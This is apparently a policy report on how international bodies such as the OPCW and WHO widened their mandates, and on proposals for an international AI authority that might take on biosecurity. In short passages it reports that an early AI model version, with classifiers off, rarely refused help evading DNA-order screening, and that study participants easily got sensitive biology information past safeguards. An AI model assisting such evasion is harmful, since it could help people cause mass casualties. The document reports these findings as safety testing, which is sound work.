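On 23 November 2026 OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said that members owed about €20 million, nearly a quarter of the budget, and that operations would have to stop from 1 December unless money arrived, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). The Russian state agency did not name the debtors, so its report does not show that attribution caused the arrears. Russia's announced withholding could explain very little of the shortfall, because it covers only Russia's share of one small team's costs.

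Syria's cooperation with the OPCW changed with its government. In 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension in the organization's history (Arms Control Association, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Assad still did not cooperate. After his fall, inspectors and the new authorities found chemical weapons he had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026), and by September 2026 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored, according to the German broadcaster DW.

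On balance, the OPCW lost its habit of consensus and some money by taking on attribution, but it kept its core work. In October 2025 Russia still held that attribution goes beyond the treaty (TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons — Russia's representative*), but it has contested that one function and stayed in the organisation for the rest. It could do so partly because the attribution team had its own budget line. The founders of an AI authority could likewise fund any disputed new subject separately, so that a government could refuse to pay for it without withholding money from everything else.

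The OPCW's record is less reassuring when powerful states are themselves under suspicion. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) pointed out that Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, and that no official OPCW investigation followed when the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024. He concluded that an AI agreement would also depend on the consent of the strongest states.

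### The WHO's emergency powers

The World Health Organization lost its largest funder. Its emergency powers grew out of the SARS outbreak of 2003. At the time, its health regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. It relied on governments to report their own outbreaks, and China had concealed how far SARS had spread.

The WHO had no specific legal power to issue that spring's travel warnings, which covered Toronto, Hong Kong and parts of mainland China. It lifted the Toronto warning within a week, after a Canadian delegation flew to Geneva to complain.

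This was creep in the strict sense, but the WHO suffered little for it. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to use reports from unofficial sources and to alert other countries to threats. In 2005 it adopted new regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind 196 states. They made three main changes:

- Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might be an international emergency, whatever the disease.
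- The WHO can use information from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify it.
- The Director-General can declare an emergency after consulting experts, even if the affected government disagrees, and can issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel.

The WHO's recommendations are not binding, and it cannot punish a state that ignores them or breaks its regulations. It also cannot send a team into a country without permission.

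COVID-19 exposed these limits on the WHO's power. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus publicly praised China's openness in January 2020, while some of his staff complained privately that China was not giving them enough data. He declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after his expert committee had split on the question. The WHO advised against travel restrictions, but most governments imposed them. A team that went to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the virus's origins did not get the raw data it wanted on the first patients.

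Governments responded by negotiating two texts. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, adopted in 2024, created a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The pandemic agreement, a new treaty, passed in committee in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It states that the WHO's staff have no power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

States cannot sign the pandemic agreement until they finish an annex on how laboratories share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Governments planned to adopt the annex in May 2026 but have not finished it. They disagree mostly about what each side should give up. Poorer countries want guaranteed access to the products,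 while countries with large drug industries want to keep the companies' obligations light.

### Whether overreach explains the American withdrawal

In July 2020, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect a year later. The order gave four reasons: the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and other crises, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and American dues out of proportion to China's.

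Overreach would better explain the US departure from the WHO if the United States had left soon after the WHO gained power, had complained mainly about that power, and had stayed in weaker bodies. But the WHO's powers grew most in 2005, and the United States accepted the new regulations and lived with them for over a decade. In 2020 the administration's main complaint was that the WHO had been too deferential to China, which is closer to accusing it of using too little authority.

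The charge of overreach did appear in 2025. The withdrawal order stopped American negotiators from working on the pandemic agreement and the amendments. In July the administration formally rejected the amendments, arguing that they would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, although the WHO could still only recommend such measures. Legitimacy depends on what people believe, so a false belief about a body's powers can harm it as much as a true one. The pandemic agreement included a sentence ruling out lockdown orders to calm this fear, but it did not persuade the administration.

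The other American withdrawals are the best evidence that overreach was not the main cause. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews scientific research, and the International Renewable Energy Agency, which mostly gives advice. Neither can impose anything on its members, so the administration was objecting to their subjects, their cost or multilateral work in general.

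Overreach probably played a small part in the United States' withdrawal from the WHO, mostly as a fear about future powers. Keeping the WHO's powers weak did not protect it from large consequences. It cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and the United States left without paying roughly $260 million in dues.

### Research on authority, contestation and exit

Two cases, both American, can't support a general rule about withdrawal. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas looked for one in *Hello, goodbye* (2019). They found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations over some seventy years from 1945.

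Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether domestic politics, features of the organisation, or geopolitics best explained why states leave. Geopolitics explained it best, and nationalism at home was not the key driver. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when an important member had already left, and when fewer of the members were democracies.

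The American departure from the WHO fits the first of these patterns, and Argentina's fits the second, since its government announced its withdrawal about two weeks after Trump's order. The finding on nationalism may not hold for the recent wave of withdrawals, because the data mostly predate it. In a later book covering 534 organisations and 198 states, the same researchers argue that governments often use exit to bargain for changes. The United States has left UNESCO twice and rejoined both times, and in 2025 it gave notice of a third departure.

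Michael Zürn, Martin Binder and Matthias Ecker-Ehrhardt argued in 2012 that as international bodies gain authority, more people notice them and dispute what they do. In their account, technical expertise and the consent of governments are no longer enough to justify a body's decisions once it overrules some members or reaches into domestic policy. Zürn developed this into a general theory in a 2018 book, adding that dissatisfied governments may respond by building rival institutions.

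The theory explains well why protesters gathered outside meetings of the IMF and the World Trade Organization but not outside those of the postal union. To cover the WHO, it relies on Zürn's broad definition of authority, which includes expert advice that people feel they ought to follow. The WHO had a great deal of such authority in 2020, although almost none of its advice was binding. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because nearly any body that people argue about can be said to have had some authority.

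Public challenges to a body need not harm it. Zürn and his co-authors expected authority to produce demands for stronger institutions as well as resistance. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), by Thomas Sommerer and colleagues, partly supports this expectation. It uses media reports to trace public challenges to 32 organisations from 1985 to 2020, and finds that only some went through a legitimacy crisis. A crisis could weaken or strengthen an organisation, depending partly on who was challenging it.

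None of these studies was designed to test whether a body that had recently taken on a new subject was more likely to lose members. But they suggest that the founders of an AI authority should worry more about a rift between its largest members than about exactly how far its powers extend. A wider mandate would matter mainly because it would give those members more to disagree about.

### The cost of standing aside

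A body can also lose legitimacy by refusing to act. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, made this argument when he opened the 2018 special session. He told members that the failure to hold anyone accountable had alarmed international opinion, and that without accountability chemical weapons might become acceptable again. More than 64 countries had approved the request for the session (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). If the OPCW had continued to confirm attacks without saying who carried them out, those governments might well have taken the work elsewhere. France had already assembled a separate group of states to share evidence.

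The WHO's response to Ebola is the usual example of damage through inaction. The disease was spreading in West Africa by March 2014, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it out of control in June, but the WHO declared an emergency only in August. More than 11,000 people died. In September the UN created an emergency mission for Ebola, its first for a disease. Yet Ebola was plainly the WHO's job, so this failure inside its mandate is weaker evidence about inaction on subjects just outside a body's mandate.

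Renewable energy is a closer match. The International Energy Agency, which rich countries founded in 1974 after an oil crisis, concentrated on fossil fuels and nuclear power for decades. Germany and other governments thought it was neglecting renewables, so in 2009 they founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, and 75 states signed on the first day. The older agency kept its members and budget, and later did much more on renewables. It lost its monopoly by neglecting them, but that was a much smaller loss than the WHO's in 2026.

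The worry about inaction is therefore real, but it does not justify every kind of expansion. If an AI authority's testers found that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, keeping quiet would damage the authority. They could avoid most of the criticism by warning governments and the WHO, and the authority would not need power over laboratories to do that. The OPCW took on the job of naming culprits in chemical attacks only after the body that used to do it had closed, and only with a two-thirds vote of its members.

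## What existing and proposed AI bodies are allowed to do

The bodies in the earlier cases mostly had staff experts, binding rules or a reliable budget before they took on new work. The international bodies that deal with AI in December 2026 have much less. They study, discuss and measure, and governments have limited both their powers and the subjects they can cover.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

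In August 2025 a UN resolution set up two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes one main report a year, which should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where governments, companies and others compare their approaches. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue does not negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

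The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding resolution for both bodies, restricts their activities to "the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted it without a vote. Another Assembly resolution, on military AI, excludes the civilian domain.

The boundary between military and non-military AI depends on what people use the AI for, so the same model can fall on either side. The panel may assess whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but a state's use of that model in a weapons programme would be a military matter. Nuclear command is clearly excluded, and the panel could study it only if the Assembly changed the panel's terms.

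In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

The panel and the Dialogue could both change soon. The chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will consult governments on priorities for AI governance. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the two bodies continue. Unlike most UN bodies, they will have had little time to develop their own practices before governments review them.

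### A new organisation in Shanghai and a network of institutes

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China proposed the organization and will host it. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries among the founders. The United States did not sign. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the treaty, according to Xinhua.

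WAICO comes closest to being an AI authority because it has a treaty and member states. But its stated aims are cooperation, access to AI and the safe use of AI, and China's foreign ministry said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in poorer countries. None of this includes the power to check compliance with rules or enforce them. WAICO may matter more later as a rival to a stricter authority, since a government that disliked that authority could point to its WAICO membership instead.

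National AI institutes do more technical work. In 2024 a group of mostly rich countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, formed a network of their AI safety institutes to share methods for testing advanced models. The network has no power over its members, which do not include China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Chesterman and Hall, 2026, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*).

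In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and changed their work. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but was also told to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that the administration thought burdensome for American companies.

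These are government offices, so ministers could change their scope with an announcement. An international body's staff would have to follow several governments at once, but Liu's work suggests that they too would notice which subjects had gone out of favour. Testing for biological risks survived both changes, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI authority to do this testing. However, both governments used their own staff and could keep the results secret.

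### Demands for more and American resistance

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A UN News report, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), says he wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. It also quotes him asking governments only to "begin discussions", which is a much smaller request. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue either version.

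The United States is unlikely to help. Four days before Guterres spoke, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In September Trump had hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code on AI safety. A voluntary code is compatible with shared testing methods but hardly compatible with outside oversight of American models.

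Britain is trying a smaller forum, the G20 group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that it would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 usefully includes both the United States and China, but its leaders usually make political commitments, and it has no permanent secretariat to check whether they are kept.

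### Proposals for an AI authority

Researchers and companies have proposed much stronger bodies. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Their list of open questions included how an institution's members should vote and what rules should govern changes to its mandate. Later proposals answer these questions quite differently, sometimes only by implication.

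Belfield would model an International AI Agency on the IAEA. It would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor compliance, and promote research and shared access. Countries that did not comply could not import the most advanced AI chips. The agency would cover models by the amount of computation used to train them, initially about $10^{26}$ operations. It would develop in five phases:

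1. National institutes test new models.
2. The institutes share data and methods.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

This is growth in authority over one subject, but the plan could also extend to biology. Belfield expects the institutes to go on to test biological design tools, which are AI systems for designing proteins and other biological molecules. Because these tools are AI models, an agency could cover them without adding a new subject to its treaty. Developers can train them with far less computation than general-purpose models, so the agency would probably have to lower its computation threshold to include them, which would bring in a new industry. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly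 on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Computing power is a convenient basis for a mandate because training a leading model requires huge, expensive and visible data centres. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made those data centres less necessary.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states instead of inspecting companies. It would check whether each state regulated AI to an agreed standard. Members could then refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, and stop selling those states chips. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly proposed, in a message to the Bridgetown summit, that countries make market access conditional on a set of security principles.

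Certification would probably be the easiest design to widen. An organisation that already assessed national AI regulators could add a question about how the state regulates companies that sell synthetic DNA, much as the FATF added terrorist finance to its standards, without sending foreign inspectors into laboratories. But the organisation would learn only what national regulators knew and were willing to show, and states with no say in the standards could object, as many do with the FATF. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which excludes nuclear command.

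Another proposal, called IAIGO, is for an organisation that would deal only with catastrophic risks from AI. This would keep it out of disputes about copyright, jobs or bias, but the limit depends on the severity of the harm, not the subject. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be a catastrophe, and so would a nuclear launch caused by a faulty AI warning system. Staff could make a reasonable case for working on either, so founders who wanted to keep the organisation out of biosecurity and nuclear weapons would need to exclude those fields by name.

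OpenAI has supported a US-led body with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum. Including both countries would give such a body influence over most of the leading developers, but it could take on little that either country opposed.

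Chesterman and Hall, who both served on a UN advisory body on AI, object that Altman's article did not mention the UN. They want an International AI Agency that keeps a global evidence base, supports common standards for testing and incident reporting, and helps governments build up their regulators. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without the United States or China, and they think neither country should hold up the process. The agency would grow by gaining members and trust. This is a practical way to begin advisory work, though an agency without either country could not require much of the companies that matter most.

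The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent the early creation of AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the level in Belfield's plan. It would also monitor AI chips and restrict some kinds of research. The treaty's technical thresholds can be revised, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. Like adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, these revisions would change how strict the rules are without extending them to a new subject. A large enough revision could still bring thousands of additional laboratories and companies under the treaty.

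| Proposal | Subject | Main powers | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The most advanced AI models | Standards, monitoring, inspection of data centres | Authority grows in phases |
| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI | Certifying states, with trade restrictions by members | New questions in the certification standard |
| OpenAI | Advanced AI | Benchmarks, information sharing, policy coordination | Little without American and Chinese consent |
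| Chesterman and Hall | AI's risks and benefits | Evidence, standards, help for regulators | More members over time |
| MIRI | Development of very capable AI | Bans on large training runs, chip monitoring, research limits | Revised technical thresholds |

### One broad body or several narrow ones

All of these proposals start with AI, so adding biosecurity or nuclear command would broaden a specialised body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single central institution with a set of separate ones.

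Cihon and his co-authors argue that a central body has more political weight and can coordinate policies that would otherwise conflict. It is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to a small state that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings. With several bodies, governments can take each issue to whichever forum suits them. But a central body is slow to set up and hard to change if its founders design it badly. It also has to choose between broad membership and demanding obligations, because demanding obligations drive members away. Cihon and his co-authors conclude that a well-designed central body could do better than scattered ones, but that a badly designed one could be worse than having none.

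The European Economic Community's broad mandate let its staff trade a concession in one field for a concession in another, which Euratom's staff could not do. But disputes also spread more easily between issues when one body handles them all. At the OPCW, for example, a dispute over attributing chemical attacks ended consensus on the whole budget. Hooghe and Marks also found that members of bodies with broader mandates are less willing to give up their vetoes.

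The best arrangement is probably one broad body to gather evidence and several narrow ones to carry out inspections. Studying how AI affects biology or nuclear risk is inexpensive and benefits from having different specialists in one place. Inspections depend on the consent of particular industries and ministries. If one body did all the inspections, a dispute over access to virology laboratories could endanger the access to data centres that governments had already accepted.

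Separate inspectorates leave some problems uncovered. If one inspectorate checked AI models and another checked laboratories, neither would necessarily check the companies that sell DNA. Agreements to share incident reports would help, but someone would still have to be responsible for whatever neither inspectorate covers.

### How the voting rule changes the result

Whichever design governments choose, they also have to decide how members could widen the body's mandate later. Suppose an AI authority has 100 members. Member A holds 45 per cent of the members' computing power, B holds 25 per cent, C holds 15 per cent, and the other 97 share the remaining 15 per cent equally.

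These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Camelli and de Mooij, citing an ITU report, write that the United States, China and the European Union have over half of the world's most powerful data centres, while more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs.

Three voting rules are possible:

- Under consensus, one objection blocks a proposal.
- Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 67 votes if everyone votes.
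- Under a double majority, a proposal needs 67 votes from members that together hold at least half of the computing power.

The last of these resembles the Montreal Protocol's original voting rule, with computing power in place of chemical consumption. If large members with a combined share of $P$ per cent and $n$ small members vote in favour, their share of computing power is

$$s = P + \frac{15n}{97}$$

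The table applies the rules to six possible widenings. Who opposes each one is an assumption.

| New task | Members against | Votes for | Supporters' computing power | Consensus | Two-thirds | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish studies on AI and pathogens | None | 100 | 100% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Require tests of AI models for biological risk | 20 small members | 80 | 97% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
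| Check companies that sell synthetic DNA | A and 7 small members | 92 | 54% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inspect biological laboratories | A and B | 98 | 30% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inspect nuclear command systems | A, B and C | 97 | 15% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Police the trade in AI chips | 57 small members | 43 | 91% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A consensus rule protects every member, but it allows only the studies and blocks even AI model testing, which all three large members want. An authority with this rule would probably stagnate, or its staff would informally expand its work to avoid asking members for approval.

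The two-thirds rule allows the most expansion, but some of that expansion would achieve little. If A and B left after losing the vote on laboratories, the remaining members would hold 30 per cent of the original computing power. The authority could inspect laboratories in 98 countries but could no longer monitor most work on advanced AI. If all three left over nuclear command, the authority could not inspect their nuclear command systems either.

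A double majority filters out these cases and stops the large members from imposing rules on the rest, as the vote on the chip trade shows. But it does not protect every large member. A loses the vote on DNA companies because B, C and 90 small members have just over half of the computing power. If the founders raised the requirement from half to two-thirds, A would have a veto, since the others together hold only 55 per cent. B and C could then block a proposal together but not separately. The percentage would therefore be one of the hardest things to negotiate, and the members would all know whom each number favoured.

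The founders would also have to decide whether to count data centres by location, which would give votes to the host countries, or by ownership, which would give them to the companies' home states. The results would differ because American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI, according to figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, and many of these are in other countries. In either case, shares would change as companies built more data centres, so the founders would need to set a date for recalculating them.

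Even a double majority may not be enough for a proposal that includes inspections, because a state that lost the vote on DNA companies could refuse to let inspectors in. The founders could use a double majority to tighten existing AI rules and require each state to ratify any new subject, accepting that some states would stay out.

### Five questions for any extension

Voting strength only partly explains why some bodies expanded their mandates and others did not. The earlier cases suggest five questions to ask about a proposed extension, each of which needs separate answers for advice, standards and inspection. The question about powerful states should usually carry the most weight, since a favourable answer has often made the others easier to resolve.

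1. **Is it lawful?** The WHO's question about nuclear weapons failed this test. Founders can avoid much of the trouble by naming possible new subjects in the treaty.
2. **Do the states that matter want it?** These are the states whose absence would defeat the purpose, or who can threaten others for going ahead, as the United States did over the IMO's carbon price.
3. **Can anyone check compliance?** A new subject needs something that inspectors can find and measure, and access to the places where it is likely to be, which inspectors in Iraq lacked before 1991.
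4. **Does another body already do the work?** If so, members can reject the extension at little cost, as the United States did at the ITU. An existing body may also have better experts and resent the competition.
5. **Will the people under inspection tolerate it?** Laboratories, companies and armed forces all have something they are entitled to hide, so inspectors have to be able to answer a narrow question without learning the rest, as the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier would have allowed.

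## Could an AI authority take on biosecurity?

An AI authority could work on biosecurity in at least three ways, which would require very different things from governments. It could test whether AI models would help someone misuse biology. It could set rules for biological design tools, for the sensitive data that developers train them on, and for the companies that make DNA to order. Or it could inspect laboratories.

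The case for extending the authority into any of these areas has five premises:

1. AI materially raises biological risk.
2. Part of that risk is best controlled at the model.
3. An AI authority would already have the access that the work needs.
4. No competent body holds the field.
5. States would consent.

These premises are much stronger for testing models than for inspecting laboratories, where most of them fail.

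### Whether AI raises biological risk

Some AI companies now think their models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), a safety report published with its September model, the American company Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of this kind. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. A company has some interest in making its models look powerful, but this judgement also makes the public version less useful, because Anthropic blocks its users from some biological work.

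Outside testers have reached broadly similar conclusions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship model, released in November, as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

Experiments with novices have had more mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts tried. Nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

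*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks relevant to working with viruses in a real laboratory. Only 6.6 per cent of the group using the internet without language models completed the core tasks, and the group with models did not do significantly better. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have been no help or might have more than doubled the success rate.

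The two experiments are compatible, because a person can know what to do and still lack the manual skill to do it. But the laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025, so its models were more than a year older than those on sale in December 2026. The trial is good evidence that practical skill was a barrier in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that it still is.

Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in which researchers used Anthropic's models for work that could have aided a weapons programme. The company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), none of these cases involved its most capable class of models.

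In *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, Nathan Paxton calls these the first incidents of their kind that Anthropic has documented. But he warns that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. In one case the model answered because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which is also how scientists make some vaccines.

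The first premise is therefore probably true, though nobody knows how much AI raises the risk. AI is also only one of several causes. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists cheaper DNA and laboratory automation alongside AI among the developments giving new groups abilities once limited to state programmes. An AI authority could not address the other causes without a wider mandate.

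### What developers can control at the model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block such requests. Only a few companies make the leading models, so a fix by one of them can protect many users within days.

SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It found that, with the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA companies make on orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the update added a second safeguard. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

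Safeguards also block legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because they were stopping too much harmless work, though it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. The company sells a less restricted form of the same underlying model to organisations it has vetted, including some in biomedical research (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). So a private company is deciding which biologists to trust. A common international standard could at least stop developers from competing for customers by weakening their safeguards.

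Model safeguards don't cover everything, though. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that people can download open-source models, modify them and run them without any company watching. Biological design tools are a bigger problem. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 per cent of them had any safety measures in 2025. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of the tools high-risk, eight of them open-source.

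The second premise still holds because it requires only that part of the risk be best controlled at the model. It makes more sense to control the rest later, when someone has to turn a design into physical material.

### What access an AI authority would have

To test safeguards properly, the authority would need versions of a model with the safeguards switched off, like those OpenAI gave SecureBio. An authority founded to test advanced AI would presumably get such access anyway.

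An AI authority would have more trouble getting the biological knowledge. Some of the best test questions draw on what governments know about past weapons programmes, and governments would not share that with an international staff. The results would also be sensitive, because a list of the dangerous questions a model answers well would help people seeking to cause harm. One solution, borrowed from the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier, is for national institutes to run the secret tests and tell the authority only whether a model had passed. The authority would then need some way to check the institutes, perhaps by having two of them test the same model separately.

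The authority would have much less access to biological design tools. University groups can train these tools with relatively little computing power, so monitoring large data centres would miss most of them. The authority would also start with no access to DNA companies or laboratories. The third premise is therefore true for model testing and mostly false for everything else.

### A weapons treaty without inspectors

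An AI authority that took on biosecurity would enter a field that is already partly regulated. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly every state has joined. But the convention has no inspectors, partly because the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and Western governments thought such weapons had little military value. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

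The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. American, British and Russian experts visited some of one another's sites in the early 1990s, but the visits stalled when Russia would not open its military laboratories.

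By then the convention's members had asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically possible. In 1992 and 1993 the experts examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images, sampling and inspections. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. In 1994 the members set up another group to negotiate a protocol to the convention, and by the spring of 2001 the group's chairman had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

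The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories and large vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations. The proposed system was far weaker than the chemical weapons regime, but it would have given the convention its first professional staff.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

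On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft and that changes to the text would not help. He gave three main reasons:

- Inspectors would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme can use the same equipment as legitimate research.
- Visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.
- The protocol could weaken export controls on biological equipment, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

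The objection about catching cheats is strong. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium they measure with the amount a bomb needs. Biology has no equivalent quantity because organisms reproduce, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. But European governments never expected the protocol to catch everyone. They thought random visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, which is a lower but reasonable standard.

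The United States also had reason to worry that inspectors might expose legitimate secrets, but its secrecy weakened its case against inspections. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects that critics thought came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and inspectors might have asked fair questions about them.

The negotiations worked by consensus and stopped after the American refusal. Other governments, including Russia, China and Iran, had their own objections to parts of the draft, so it might have failed anyway. In December 2001 the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

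### The working group and the offer of AI verification

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again and created a working group on seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes its progress as slow. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections.

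On 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to worry less about the details and use the political opening.

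Few details followed. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. Instead, at a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

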